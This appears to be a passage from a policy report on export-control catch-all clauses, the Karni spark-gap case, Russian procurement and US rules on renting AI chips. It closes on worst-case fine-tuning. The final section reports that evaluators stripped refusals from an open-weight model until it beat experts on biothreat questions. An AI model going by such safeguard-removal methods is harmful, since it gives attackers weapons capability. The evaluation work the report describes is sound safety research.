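Iraq was the main reason governments adopted catch-all clauses. Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had bought unlisted dual-use goods to build listed nuclear equipment, and it bought goods for its missiles and chemical weapons similarly. In December 1990, a few months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which led to the American clauses. A longer control list would not have solved the problem, because pumps, pipes and computers have so many buyers that licensing every sale would have held up ordinary trade, and a purchasing agent could still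 have switched to an unlisted substitute.

BIS has since widened one of these clauses and added others. The clause on chemical and biological weapons covered only certain countries of concern until BIS's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended it worldwide, in line with the Australia Group's guidelines. BIS added a clause on military uses in China in 2007. In January 2021 it added another on military intelligence, after Congress had directed the President to control Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services.

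### The American clauses

The US clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover items "subject to the EAR", mainly American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with them.

| Section | Use that requires a licence | Items covered | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives, nuclear facilities without international safeguards, and some fuel plants even with safeguards | Any | Everywhere except a list of exempt countries |
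| 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, or any that will deliver weapons of mass destruction | Any | Countries of missile concern for the first use, almost everywhere for the second |
| 744.4 | Chemical or biological weapons, and whole plants for certain chemical weapons precursors | Any | Everywhere for weapons, outside the Australia Group for plants |
| 744.21 | Making, maintaining or operating military equipment, or supplying a military end user | Any for Belarus and Russia, certain listed items for the rest | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela |
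| 744.22 | Supporting military intelligence | Any | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and heavily restricted countries such as Iran and North Korea |

The nuclear clause applies if the exporter knows that someone will use the item "directly or indirectly" in a listed activity. The activities in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* include research on a nuclear explosive and the manufacture of its components. They also include separating isotopes or reprocessing spent fuel at a plant under international inspection, since such a plant could make bomb material. When officials review an application, they consider whether the item suits the stated use, whether that use suits the buyer, whether the buyer has a record of secret purchasing, and whether the recipient country has adequate export controls.

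The missile clause can apply even when the exporter lacks important facts. For example, an exporter who knows that a part is going into a drone in a country of missile concern needs a licence even if they cannot find out how far the drone flies or whether it will carry a weapon of mass destruction.

The chemical and biological weapons clause allows no licence exceptions. According to BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, officials decide case by case whether an export would make a "material contribution" to such weapons, and refuse the licence if it would.

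The two military clauses depend more on who the buyer is. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* counts armed forces and national police as military end users, along with anyone whose activities are meant to support military end uses. A truck factory that repairs tanks could therefore be one. BIS's list of military end users is incomplete for organisations inside the countries concerned, so exporters have to assess unlisted ones themselves. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the end users are the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Officials refuse licence applications under this rule by default.

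Catch-all clauses cover different items for different recipients, which affects whether exporting an AI model requires a licence. Suppose an American company wants to send a Chinese tank manufacturer the weights of a model that fits no entry on the control list. Section 744.21 would not require a licence on the basis of the company's knowledge alone, because for China it covers only certain listed items. The company would need a licence to send the same weights to a Russian tank manufacturer, or to the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (July 2024) proposed changes to both military clauses and a new control on "military-support" end users. But in June 2026, BIS's overview of Part 744 still described the China rule as limited to listed items.

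### What counts as knowledge

An exporter needs a licence under these clauses if it knows about the forbidden use or if BIS has given notice that a licence is required.

Knowledge here includes not only being sure of a fact, as in everyday speech, but also being aware of a "high probability" that it is true or will become true. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A sales manager who reads in a customer's message that a solvent is for a nerve agent plant has knowledge. A manager who sees only the first half of that message and tells the customer not to send the rest very probably has it too.

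The EAR have used this standard since 1996. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a corporate compliance blog, the US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same words since 1988 to cover companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking where the money goes. Neither law gives a percentage. BIS (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", meaning just over 50%, and offering a safe harbour to exporters who took specified precautions. The definition still refers to a high probability.

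The exporter's knowledge has to concern the export in question. A glassware company may know that some laboratory glass ends up in weapons programmes without knowing that an order from a university in Lisbon will end up there.

### Notice by is-informed letter

BIS can also require a licence by telling a company that it needs one, usually in what exporters call an is-informed letter. The letter may cover one shipment, or all shipments of specified items to a particular customer. BIS needs to find only an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the item for the forbidden purpose or divert it to that purpose. This standard is easier to meet than knowledge, because BIS does not have to show that the company knows anything or that the customer will definitely misuse the item. BIS can also base its finding on intelligence that the company has never seen.

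Under the weapons clauses and section 744.21, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give specific notice. The notice may be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the company must stop the transaction until it obtains a licence. A company is still responsible for what it knows even if it has received no letter.

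BIS can also use notice to extend a clause to items the clause would not otherwise cover. Under section 744.21, an exporter's own knowledge triggers the clause only for certain listed items, but BIS can require a licence for "any item" that carries an unacceptable risk of military use in China. BIS could therefore stop the sale of the AI model to the Chinese tank manufacturer by writing to the American company.

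The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government does not publish them, and public restrictions on the same buyers often follow. According to the same article, the June 2026 directive on two of Anthropic's hosted models probably rested on the same power, though it was far broader than earlier letters.

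### Red flags

Buyers rarely tell an exporter that a product is meant for a weapon, so BIS publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances that should make an exporter suspicious. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, the customer turns down routine installation, offers cash for an expensive machine that buyers normally finance, or knows little about the product but still wants it. A freight company may be listed as the final destination, or the goods may take an unusual route. An order for enough military spare parts to service a hundred aircraft is suspicious if the destination country has only two.

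If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally accept what the customer says and has no duty to check it. If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire and then reassess all the information. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. If doubts remain, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application. An exporter who ships anyway risks BIS later treating the unexplained red flag as evidence of knowledge.

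BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for. Such a policy would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a company is not excused because only a sales representative received a warning.

One of the newer red flags is a customer's request to service or upgrade an item that a third party has altered, after export, for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. BIS wrote it with chipmaking equipment in mind, but a model developer could face something similar. A customer might ask for help with a model that another firm has fine-tuned on missile test data, and the developer would learn from the request about a use that nobody mentioned at the time of the sale.

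### How the European clauses differ

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 has its own catch-all clauses for unlisted dual-use items. Article 4 covers three uses: weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military items that someone has exported from the EU illegally. What an exporter has to do depends on how much the exporter knows and how the information arrived:

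- **Informed.** If the national authority has told the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for one of these uses, the exporter needs an authorisation.
- **Aware.** If the exporter is aware that the items are intended for such a use, the exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation.
- **Grounds for suspecting.** If the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use, Article 4 itself imposes no duty. Each member state may pass a law that requires an authorisation in these cases.

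Suppose a Dutch company sells unlisted pumps and learns from an engineer's email that the buyer will install them in a nerve agent plant. The company is now aware of the intended use and must notify the Dutch authority. If it knows only that the buyer shares an address with a military chemistry institute, it may merely have grounds for suspicion, and its duties depend on national law. An American company that learned about the nerve agent plant would need a licence without waiting for an official to decide. If it knew only about the shared address, it would have a red flag to resolve. The EU regulation does not define "aware" or include anything like the American wording on high probability, so EU exporters have less guidance on when a strong suspicion becomes awareness.

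The EU's definition of military end use is also narrower than the American one. It covers building an item into listed military equipment, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes it. If an embargoed country's army wanted a language model to translate captured documents, that use would probably fall outside all three categories. Under US rules, the army's status as a military end user could be enough to trigger controls, at least for Russia.

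Article 5 separately covers cyber-surveillance items, which are dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The uses of concern are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, so the clause can apply where there is neither a weapon nor an arms embargo. Like Article 4, it distinguishes between exporters who are informed, aware or suspicious, but it refers to awareness "according to its due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter has investigated. Article 5 combines a design test with a use test. A model that a company had fine-tuned to pick out dissidents from intercepted messages might meet both. A general-purpose model with the same ability would probably fail the design test, even if a secret police force had ordered it.

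Articles 9 and 10 let one country's controls spread to others. Under Article 9, a member state may restrict unlisted items for reasons of human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for chipmaking equipment. The European Commission publishes the national lists. Under Article 10, an authority in another member state can require authorisation for the export of an item on one of these lists by informing the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a use that raises the same kinds of concern. A government that listed a type of AI model could therefore give other member states a legal basis for stopping individual exports.

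### Two hundred spark gaps

In 2003 Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. A triggered spark gap is a very fast electrical switch that hospitals use in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also be used to detonate a nuclear weapon.

Karni's customer was Humayun Khan, who ran a company in Islamabad called Pakland. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators* (2005), Khan first approached him around 2002 for oscilloscopes, instruments that display electrical signals and can be used in nuclear weapons testing. Exporting them to Pakistan required a US licence, but Karni bought them in the United States, had them sent to South Africa and forwarded them to Pakistan without one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes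 ... and proliferation risks* reports that a New York firm supplied one oscilloscope but balked at a further order for 36 after Karni told it to keep quiet about the end user.

In June 2003 Khan asked for spark gaps. Karni tried the manufacturer's French sales representative, who told him that the order needed a US export licence and that he would have to certify that the devices would stay in South Africa and serve no nuclear purpose. Karni told Khan he would not go on. In emails quoted in Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005), Khan replied that this was a "genuinely medical requirement" and urged him to find another source. Karni answered "WILL DO" nine hours later.

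Karni placed the order through a broker in New Jersey. The spark gaps would travel from Massachusetts to Cape Town in three shipments of 66 or 67 each, and then to Pakistan through Dubai. A South African hospital could buy them without a licence, so Karni's office named Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto as the end user. The Christian Science Monitor reports that when the shipper asked about the end user, Karni invented a company called Mask Technology and a contact named Lamar de Wet. The firm's only employee was Karni's assistant, who told callers that Mr de Wet was away on business.

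An anonymous source had alerted US agents in July. The manufacturer, PerkinElmer, agreed to disable the devices and let the sale go ahead. Agents tracked the first 66 devices, which reached Cape Town on 6 October and Islamabad on 21 October. South African police searched Karni's office in December, and US agents arrested him when he arrived in Denver on 1 January 2004. He pleaded guilty to five charges. The sentencing guidelines indicated 87 to 108 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 because he had helped the investigation. BIS's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005) announced that a grand jury had charged Khan in April 2005. Khan said that someone else had ordered the equipment in his name.

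Prosecutors did not need a catch-all clause, because spark gaps were on the control list and required a licence for export to Pakistan. Exporting them to South Africa for medical use required no licence, so for the first leg of the journey the seller was in much the same position as the seller of an unlisted item. Inspecting a spark gap would not have shown whether it was going to a clinic or a bomb, so evidence of its intended use had to come from the order.

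The clearest warning was the size of Karni's order. He wanted 200 spark gaps, more than thirty times the five or six that PerkinElmer told Mother Jones customers most often ordered. A spark gap in a lithotripter can fire hundreds of thousands of times, so hospitals seldom need new ones. When Iraqi hospitals asked for small numbers in the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency could confirm that each one was used properly, and the Iraqis had to return a used spark gap to get a new one. An order for 200 might still have had an innocent explanation, such as a distributor stocking up for a whole region.

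The customer's identity made that explanation much harder to believe. Baragwanath Hospital had no lithotripter in 2003 and bought its first in November 2004. Its managers told Mother Jones they had never heard of Karni. A call to the hospital would probably have exposed the story, but a call to Mask Technology reached Karni's assistant.

The route removed most of the remaining doubt, because a hospital in Soweto has no reason to send its equipment to Islamabad through Dubai. But the manufacturer would ordinarily have seen only the delivery to Cape Town, and agents saw the rest because they were already following the package. Seema Gahlaut, an export control researcher at the University of Georgia, estimated that there was about a 50 percent chance the deals would have stayed hidden without the tip. Two earlier sellers had asked questions or refused to sell, and Karni had gone to other sellers.

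### From spark gaps to models

CSET argues that the American clauses already apply to AI. The weapons clauses cover any software or technology subject to the EAR, so BIS can act without first listing models or setting a technical threshold. In CSET's example, a foreign company plans to send an American model to an organisation in another country, and BIS sees a risk that the model will help develop a missile. BIS can tell the company that it needs a licence, and would probably refuse to grant one. Separate rules restrict how Americans may help such weapons programmes, whatever software is involved.

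According to CSET, the clauses do not apply if the exporter has neither knowledge nor notice from BIS, if foreigners abroad use foreign-made items outside US jurisdiction, or if everything happens inside the United States and no foreign person is involved. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) doubts that broad controls on AI software would work and wants any new controls to be narrow.

Under catch-all clauses, the need for a licence does not depend directly on how easily a model can be adapted. An exporter that knows a customer wants a model for a nerve agent programme needs a licence, even if the model is poor at chemistry and would take a year to retrain. Without such knowledge, the exporter needs no licence under these clauses even for a model that someone could adapt over a weekend to give competent weapons advice, unless BIS has sent a letter requiring one. Officials consider capability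 later, when they judge how much the export would contribute to the weapon.

BIS applied the clauses to an earlier stage of AI development on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The policy statement from BIS (2025) concerns advanced chips used to train models for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A licence requirement may arise when there is knowledge that the resulting model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence end use or end user. The statement covers three activities:

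- exporting the chips to anyone, including a foreign data centre company, that will use them for such training
- transferring chips already in a data centre to a new user or a new use for the same purpose
- support by Americans for the training, such as performing a contract or service.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 2,000 American chips to a Chinese company. If the company is training a shopping assistant, the statement adds no licence requirement. If the data centre's managers know that the model is for Chinese military intelligence, they may need a licence to reassign the chips, and an American engineer may need one to help with the training. The number of training operations doesn't matter, so a small model trained on pathogen data could be covered. BIS describes training as feeding in large quantities of data and using optimisation algorithms to improve the model's output.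 That probably includes substantial fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether it includes a short run on a few thousand examples.

BIS may also put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies have broken no rule. Being listed restricts their access to American goods.

The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks the policy may be broader than the restrictions on model weights that BIS was abandoning. The firm's *Trade Compliance Flash* points out that the statement puts data centre companies on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for weapons or military intelligence. BIS may therefore find it easier to argue that a company that asked no questions had knowledge.

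On the same day, BIS published guidance that, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), lists further red flags for chip sales and recommends checks on new customers and on data centre companies, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. It also suggests information and assurances that a seller can request, and a customer's unwillingness to provide them may be a red flag.

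## Where do catch-all clauses break down?

A catch-all clause can stop a sale only if somebody links the sale to a forbidden use in time. In the Karni case, an anonymous source made that link. The Western electronics found in Russian weapons show that often nobody does, even when governments already distrust the destination country.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), James Byrne, Gary Somerville and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems that Ukrainian forces had captured or recovered from the battlefield. The systems included cruise missiles, communications systems and electronic warfare equipment.

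*Exclusive-Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts* (MacAskill, 2022) reports that researchers found at least 450 different foreign-made components in Russian weapons, about two-thirds of them from US companies. One low-flying cruise missile, the 9M727, contained 31. More than 80 of the components were microchips that had needed a US licence for export to Russia since at least 2014. Many others are also used in household goods such as microwaves and were on no control list. Only an end-use rule could have stopped their sale to a Russian arms maker.

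The study counts kinds of components, so it does not show how many of each Russia bought, or when. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* shows a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988 on a circuit board from a 9M727. Russia probably bought most of the parts before the invasion of February 2022, so the study tests the earlier, looser rules. The 450 components show that the controls let many parts through, but wreckage contains no trace of the sales that exporters refused, so the study cannot show what share of Russia's orders the controls blocked.

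### How the parts got through

Many of the components reached Russia through distributors in Asia. Russian customs records show that in March 2021 one company imported $600,000 worth of Texas Instruments electronics through a distributor in Hong Kong. Seven months later, the same company imported $1.1 million worth of Xilinx microelectronics. A manufacturer that sells to a distributor may never learn who buys the components after that.

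Distributors also struggle to apply catch-all clauses. In RUSI's *Can the Private Sector Help Cut Russia's Silicon Lifeline?*, Daniel Salisbury contrasts them with makers of specialised nuclear or defence equipment, who may make only a few sales a year, often to customers they know well. The largest electronics distributors offer hundreds of thousands of products and add tens of thousands a year, and their customers keep changing. They can check whether each product is on a control list, but finding out what every buyer of a three-dollar chip intends to do with it is much harder. Unless there is a red flag, US law generally lets them accept what the customer tells them.

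Texas Instruments told Reuters that the parts found in the weapons were designed for commercial products. That would be a good answer if the test were what the parts were designed for, but it is irrelevant to where they went.

Some buyers also lie. Russian procurement networks, which Salisbury traces back to the KGB, use companies in third countries to hide the Russian end user and reassure the seller. They change names and addresses faster than governments update the lists of restricted companies, and some exporters may assume a customer missing from the lists is safe. Salisbury suggests searching for the customer's phone number, looking at the delivery address on Google Street View and asking technical staff whether the goods suit the stated use. Such checks would expose a crude front company but would do less against a real trading firm with a warehouse, a website and a few honest customers.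 BIS can send officials abroad to see where goods ended up, but its budget pays for too few visits to catch most diversion.

Mass-market goods cause a further problem, because a buyer who cannot get the controlled version can often use an ordinary one. Military-grade electronics withstand heat, shock and vibration. Civilian equivalents can sometimes replace them, though they fail more often, so procurement agents can "shop below the control thresholds", as Salisbury puts it. A higher failure rate is tolerable in a missile because its guidance system has to work only once. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to license parts for ordinary consumer goods such as washing machines.

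Countries can also treat the same order differently. American and European laws differ in how much an exporter must know for a catch-all clause to apply, and EU member states can differ over whether mere suspicion is enough. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) identifies gaps between American controls and those of close allies. Enforcement varies too. Salisbury describes the United States as much more assertive than most countries, and some governments as taking very little interest. A procurement agent can therefore try sellers in one country after another until one agrees.

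Software sent over the internet leaves no customs declarations like those RUSI's researchers found for chips. Order size is also less informative. PerkinElmer could tell that 200 spark gaps were far too many for a hospital, but someone who wants a model's weights needs only one copy, whether for a clinic or a missile factory. The buyer can then copy the file without going back to the seller, so the seller gets no second order that might look suspicious.

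### A list of fifty goods

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other governments greatly tightened their restrictions on exports to Russia. They also agreed on a Common High Priority list of 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs most. Each type has a customs code, such as 854231 for processors and controllers.

The list has six tiers. The first consists of integrated circuits, which Russia does not make for itself and few companies in the world supply. The others cover, roughly:

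- wireless, satellite navigation and passive electronic components
- discrete electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras
- bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components
- equipment for making and testing electronics
- computer-controlled machine tools and their components.

With the list, an exporter selling directly to Russia no longer has to work out whether a bearing will go into a tractor or a tank, because the type of product and the destination are enough to decide. Customs officers can apply the same test from the paperwork. For sales to Turkey or Hong Kong, exporters still have to judge whether the customer will send the goods on to Russia, but they know which products deserve the most suspicion.

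In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), economists at the KSE Institute in Kyiv, measured how trade in the listed goods changed. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so they added up the sales to Russia that its trading partners reported. The United Arab Emirates reported nothing and Hong Kong reported only part of its trade, but the economists estimate that their data cover 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports of these goods. Countries that fear sanctions have reasons to under-report, so the true total may be somewhat higher.

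They found that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to pre-war levels, although the country's arms factories were expanding. Direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent.

The pattern varies a good deal between products:

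| Goods | What changed |
|---|---|
| Static converters, which change electric current from one form to another | China supplied about half in 2021 and 95% in 2025 |
| Parts for transmission, radar and display equipment | China's share rose from 39% to 81%, but the value of its sales fell by more than half |
| Processors and other integrated circuits | Hong Kong largely took over from the countries that imposed controls |
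| Computer-controlled machine tools | Russia increased its imports, the only tier where it did so |

The third row is the most worrying for the controls because the chips arriving through Hong Kong may still be Western. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union with Kazakhstan and other neighbours, apart from a rise in exports of network equipment. They could not tell how much diversion went through Hong Kong, Turkey or the Emirates, because those places import so many of the same goods for their own use.

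Prices rose too, though the size of the rise depends on the comparison. By 2025, Russia was paying Chinese sellers about 300 per cent more for listed goods than their other customers paid. For most of the war, it paid less than 50 per cent above the average world price. Both figures can be true. If a Chinese company charges Russians $40 for a part that it sells to others for $10, and the world average is $30, Russians pay 300 per cent more than the company's other customers but 33 per cent more than the world average. Russia also got some goods from non-Chinese suppliers at a discount.

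Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim to have shown what caused any of the changes in these figures. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. The overall premium seems to have declined recently, and it did not immediately rise when, in December 2023, the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks for financing Russia's arms industry.

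Comparing trade values with quantities is a useful check. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports on research into Chinese ball bearings, which Russia needs for vehicles and much else. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Russia's imports rose by 76 per cent while the volume fell by 13 per cent, so the average price roughly doubled. Anyone looking only at value would have concluded that Russia was getting more bearings. The same researchers found that Turkish sellers had raised prices on sanctioned goods by 25 to 55 per cent compared with other exports.

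### Failure or higher cost?

The fall in imports is good evidence that export controls can hinder a buyer, but weaker evidence that catch-all clauses can. Imports fell steeply after governments restricted exports of specific goods to Russia, whatever their use, and many Western companies stopped selling there altogether. Before 2022, the controls depended much more on what sellers knew about their customers. End-use rules may have stopped some sales in that period, but Russian arms makers still obtained enough Western chips to use them widely in missiles.

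The 2022 controls did not cut off the parts either. An inspection of a newer Russian drone, the Geran-5, found chips from Texas Instruments and two other US companies, along with a part from Germany's Infineon, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies European security. Important buyers may also be getting more parts than the totals suggest. RUSI's *The Orlan Complex*, a joint investigation with Reuters and the Russian news site iStories, found that companies close to the maker of the Orlan-10 drone had drastically increased their imports of critical Western components after the invasion began.

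How much a higher price matters depends on what the buyer is making. Many of the components described in *Silicon Lifeline* cost only a few dollars. If each of the 31 foreign parts in a cruise missile cost $5, quadrupling the price would add $465 to the missile's cost, a negligible amount for a defence ministry. Quadrupling the price of a machine tool that costs several hundred thousand dollars would be a serious expense for a factory that needs fifty of them. For cheap parts, delay and unreliable supply can matter more than price, because one missing chip can hold up a whole missile.

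Controls on goods have repeated chances to work because a factory at war keeps needing more supplies. Even a rule that misses some orders can reduce output if it blocks enough of them. With model weights, a single leak can supply a weapons programme for years. The programme would return to the seller only for a better model or for help with the old one, so a control that slows repeat purchases offers much less protection.

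### Renting the chips instead of buying them

By 2026, US rules required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, this was generally lawful because BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and had reaffirmed this in 2014. The chips stayed outside China, so they had not been exported there.

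BIS first dealt with the renting of computing power through conditions and warnings. Its May 2025 policy statement covered training AI models for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, but only if someone knew of that purpose. A January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licensed sales to China, including that buyers screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Both approaches left data centres to find out what their customers were doing, or who they really were.

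The regulation that removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026 also added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a company needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it has knowledge, in the usual export law sense, that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and officials decide licence applications case by case.

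"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is equal to about 760 of these chips.

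Suppose a data centre in Finland has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP is 7.9 million, which is below the limit. If the customer later asks for 400 more, the total reaches 14.2 million and the data centre needs a licence. It also needs one if the extra 400 are in another city, as long as the operator has linked the two sites so that they share resources and work as one. The drafters had evidently learned from the computer clusters of the 1990s. A customer that rented 500 chips from each of two unconnected companies would be harder to catch.

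The rule also covers cases where a buyer changes the use of an item after delivery. In the Finnish example, the company that sold the chips needed no licence under this section if it did not know at the time that a Chinese customer would rent them. But US export law treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the item stays in the same rack. The data centre must therefore get a licence before it crosses the limit, and Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not it took part in the original sale. The data centre could presumably also need a licence if a Chinese company bought its largest Finnish customer.

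A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Foreign products with only a little American content often fall outside the EAR, but this rule has no minimum for American content once someone in the supply chain knows of the restricted use.

### Why the rule needed a number

Without a numerical limit, section 744.24 would have been nearly unworkable. A Chinese airline that rents a few chips in Frankfurt to answer customers' questions would have needed the same scrutiny as a laboratory training one of the world's most capable models. A data centre cannot easily tell the two apart, because it has no right to read their code, but it can count the chips it has assigned to each. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by pointing to the computing power needed to train or run advanced models, which could help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage.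 The limit lets a data centre comply by counting chips, without having to decide whether a particular model could do either.

That makes it an odd end-use rule, because the data centre has to find out who owns its customer and how much computing the customer gets, but usually need not know what the computing is for. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products that an online shop displays or the posts that a social network puts first. BIS left them out because it does not see the same threat in them. For this exception the purpose matters again, and it is still hard to check, because a company could run a recommender and train a language model on the same chips in the same week.

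BIS also imposed a licence requirement that applies even if the seller has no reason to suspect anyone. The same regulation requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements. Officials had taken the same approach to the goods restricted to Russia in 2022. In both cases, they doubted that sellers would find out enough about use, so they based the controls on the item and the destination.

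### Objections to the rule

Lawyers' first complaint is about how the regulation treats past business. Morrison Foerster says the regulation makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used chips remotely. Data centres could rely on BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014, and would reasonably object to learning now that some of that business had been unlawful. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or else "face future export restrictions". The firm also finds it unclear how that deadline interacts with the exemption for recommenders.

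BIS also put the rule into force before hearing from the companies affected. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the Commerce Department used its powers under ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment. Companies can still comment until 19 January 2027. Months of notice would have given customers time to sign contracts and move their work, but skipping it meant that nobody outside the government tested the wording first. When the intrusion software proposal was opened to comment in 2015, outside experts found many problems with its definition.

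Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of comment. Any figure will look somewhat arbitrary. The AI Diffusion Rule had a licence exception for small amounts of computing power that did not present significant security risks. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an earlier note by Wiley, gives the exception's ceiling as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, more than twice the new limit. The comparison is imperfect, because the exception covered chips shipped over a year and section 744.24 covers computing power supplied to companies from embargoed countries. Still, two rules less than two years apart set quite different thresholds for what counts as "significant".

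The limit covers the training of large models much more effectively than it covers harmful adaptation. If 760 H100s each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for a training cluster, they perform about 3 × 10^17 together. They would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in the abandoned entry for model weights, but could train the earlier example model, with 50 billion active parameters, in just under a year. Ignoring practical overheads, they could fine-tune that model on 10 million tokens in about ten seconds, and a single chip could do it in about two hours. A customer could therefore download an open-weight model and retrain it for weapons work using far less than 12 million TPP. The data centre would need a licence only under some other rule, such as the clauses on weapons and military intelligence, which again depend on knowledge or notice.

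## How can a model's adaptability to harm be measured?

Evaluators have to adapt a model themselves, test the result and record the resources used, because chip counts and training compute do not show what someone else could turn that model into. In worst-case fine-tuning, also called malicious fine-tuning, evaluators train a released model further to find the most harmful capability an attacker could give it.

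### Why tests of the released model fall short

Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of earlier open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. The released version of OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it beat the approximate expert score of 20 per cent.

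Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, describe the attacker's problem as a search. Among all the ways of adapting a model, the attacker looks for the one that gives the best performance on a harmful task. With a limit on spending, this becomes a formula for the adaptability curve:

harmful capability at budget B = highest score that any adaptation method costing B or less can reach

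The curve starts at the released model's score, since leaving the model unmodified requires no budget, and a larger budget can only raise that score. Evaluators can try only a few methods, so even their best result may be too low. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also says that standard tests give only a lower bound, and that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound. The second claim seems too generous, because a fine-tuned model's score is what one team managed, and a more skilful team might get further. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, made a similar point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, saying that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward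 a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

### Removing refusals and adding capability

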